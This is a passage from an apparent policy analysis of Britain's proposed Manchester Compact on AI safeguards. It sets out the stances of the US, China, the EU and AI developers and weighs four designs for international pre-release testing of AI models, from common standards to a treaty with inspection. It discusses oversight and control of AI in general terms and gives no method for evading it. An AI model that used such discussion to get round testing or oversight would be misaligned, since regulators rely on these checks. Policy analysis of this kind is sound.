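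On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and told MPs that he wanted leaders to agree it at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four safeguards:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
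- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third safeguard comes closest to a testing requirement, but a developer might satisfy it by letting a private evaluator read its records, without any government seeing the model. The four safeguards don't include the word "access", which Burnham had used at the UN. This may have been an oversight. According to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, he and his team were still working on the safeguards the weekend before the hearing.

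Burnham promised that AISI would publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expected something short of finished standards, which would take years to develop. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Even if a common standard requires developers to use the best available tests, those tests may miss a dangerous ability.

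#### What remains undecided

Britain has not said whether the compact would be binding, which models it would cover, who would do the checking or what would happen to a developer that refused. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes it as still a British proposal rather than an international agreement. Some people in the British government favour two stages, enikos.gr reports. The first would be standards, many already under discussion, that companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

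Politico's other sources were less patient. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and claimed that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a lot of work.

The timetable is also awkward. The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. takes over G20 presidency for 2026, Miami to host leaders’ summit*, and was due to hand it to Britain at the Miami summit. In early December 2026 the handover had not yet taken place. The American hosts were not expected to hold a separate session on technology, and Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expected little more than a speech from Burnham in Miami. Negotiators would then meet in December or January, and again in March, to settle what to aim for. Burnham told MPs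 that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards.

### Where the main parties stand

#### The United States

Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Earlier that month he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country in second place, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

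The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been more specific in May. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* quotes his plan to put "US best practices, US values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". The US does sign international texts on these terms. On 15 November it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The US would therefore be more likely to accept a compact built on NIST's testing methods than one that looked like a British rule for American companies.

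#### China

Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His proposal is close to Burnham's first safeguard, but it leaves open who would check. A year earlier, Xi had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai (Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*). China thus supports international rules more openly than the United States does, though it wants a large part in writing them. Neither of Xi's statements offers foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models.

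Britain wants to mediate between the two powers. ПРАЙМ's *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026) relays a report in The Economist that Britain is relying on AISI's reputation to do this, and that Burnham admitted it would be hard to find a framework both powers could accept.

#### The EU and the middle powers

The European Commission does not appear to have taken a public position on the compact. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, already regards testing by outside experts as a legal duty under the AI Act, so the EU could accept Burnham's third safeguard without changing much. The EU would have more reason to object if companies could cite a weaker global standard as a defence against EU enforcement.

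Britain began seeking partners among other "middle powers" before Burnham took office. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. She said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, were among those who impressed on Burnham the importance of AI. But neither is known to have promised to keep an untested model from his own country's customers, the commitment that the coalition in the illustration depends on.

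#### The developers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in a November essay. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises them as including risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators. On the day of Burnham's hearing, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). That is longer than the EU Code's 20 business days for testing, so a company can evidently tolerate a delay of this length, at least when it chooses to.

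Developers have signed common international commitments before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* reports that they would set the thresholds with input from "home governments as appropriate". The companies kept the final decision, and foreign governments gained no right to test models.

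### Whether the US–China dialogue covers testing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry describing the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and reports that the White House used similar terms. This wording does not mention testing. The two governments also did not specify what counts as an incident or what each would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

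*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent raised testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". There is no public sign that they had done so by early December. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)), which does not concern model testing.

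Even if the exchange goes ahead, it will cover only methods. Trump has ruled out going much further, saying of American AI in September, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese institute is therefore very unlikely to test an unreleased OpenAI model. Britain could still benefit. If America and China agree on how to run a hacking test, AISI can put that method into its proposed standards and expect less resistance.

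The incident channel might do more for other countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. In the United States, only state laws require such reports. If it created a federal requirement for the channel with China, Australia could reasonably ask for the same reports.

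### Four designs for a common requirement

| Design | Who must consent | What a non-member can block | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards, with each country testing for itself | Each government that adopts them, and the developer unless a law compels it | Early access to its own companies' models, but not the standards | The G20's work after the 2008 financial crisis |
| Mutual acceptance of results | Each government, which must trust the others' institutes, and the developer as above | The tester's access, which leaves every member without a result | Mutual recognition agreements in other fields |
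| A shared testing body | The governments that pay for it and supply its staff, and the developer as above | Export licences for the body's foreign staff | AISI, which Britain is offering to other countries |
| A treaty with inspection | Above all, the developers' home governments | Any inspection on its own territory | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

#### Common standards

Burnham cited the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. In his UN speech, he recalled that small working groups had agreed principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The method is encouraging because governments can agree on principles without giving up control of enforcement. But banks already needed licences in the countries where they operated, so regulators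 could impose new rules on them. Most G20 governments have no comparable power over AI developers. The United States also wanted a common response in 2009, after having to rescue its own banks.

The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. Its "Hiroshima process" produced a voluntary code for AI developers, and leading companies agreed to report on how they followed it. But Shamir and Khullar (2025) point out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of frontier models had almost disappeared from the agenda by the June 2025 summit in Canada. The leaders' statement was mostly about growth and competitiveness. Standards that depend on whoever chairs a summit can lose their backing within two years, so members of a new agreement would do better to write them into national law while governments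 are still interested.

#### Mutual acceptance and a shared body

Mutual acceptance is the least burdensome design for the developer, which takes one test and has to worry about leaks from only one tester. It is also the easiest to disrupt, because if the US government blocks the one institute that every member relies on, no member gets a result. Members could reduce this risk by approving two testers, one of them American, but they would still have to negotiate the arrangement from scratch.

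A shared testing body could give small countries a say in which questions it investigates. The closest available option is AISI, whose "capabilities and expertise" Burnham said he was opening up to other countries. Joining would save a government years of recruitment, but it would then depend on the British government as well as the US government. Britain's proposed limits on sharing cybersecurity information could also keep some results from members such as Japan. Members would probably want their own staff inside AISI and a written right to see the findings.

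A new international body would not depend on Britain, but it would have more trouble with the United States. Under an order like the one in June, it would need American licences for almost all its staff.

#### A treaty with inspection

Only a treaty could give foreign inspectors a reliable right to examine models that developers train and use internally but never sell. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) goes further and calls for an international ban on developing AI that surpasses humans, with AISI as the regulator enforcing it in Britain.

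Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium, but they would need agreed tests to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one, and the institutes still disagree about what their tests mean. The politics are also discouraging. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

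### An agreement without the United States or China

Sceptics say that an agreement without the two main producers would be worthless, and they have good arguments. The US government can stop its companies from giving models to foreign testers, as it did in June. A sales ban in five countries would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and it would not keep open-weight models such as Kimi K3 from criminals, who can download them from anywhere.

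The opposite view is that countries can set conditions for selling in their own markets without a foreign government's agreement. The EU already does this to American companies under the AI Act. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the technology company Datactic, said of AI developers that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. His argument also applies to the developers' home governments, as long as those governments don't retaliate.

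Common requirements could still be useful without US participation. A group of middle powers could require incident reports, safety documents and independent checks for models sold to their hospitals and banks, and the US government would have little reason to stop a company from supplying these. The group could also test Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, although only after their release. Sceptics are right that the most ambitious requirement, an official test of an American model before launch, needs the US government's tolerance, however many other countries sign.

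The members could make tolerance more likely by accepting an American evaluator's findings, as Britain could on its own. If this cut H from 300 to 100, the cost of complying would drop to 160, so three countries together worth 180 would be enough. The members should insist on approving the evaluator jointly and seeing any disagreement between it and the developer.

The G20 may not be the best place to agree on common requirements. It normally works by consensus, so the United States could block a text or weaken it until it required nothing. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government needed something like a "coalition of the willing", the term for the countries that have promised to support Ukraine after the war. That coalition has moved slowly for almost two years, which suggests that a smaller group wouldn't necessarily act quickly.

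Britain could try both routes. It could ask the whole G20 to endorse the principle that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. Trump might accept this, since the voluntary White House accord already includes outside assessments. A smaller group of countries could then specify which checks they require before a model goes on sale. If the US objected, these countries could reply that they were applying a principle it had endorsed.
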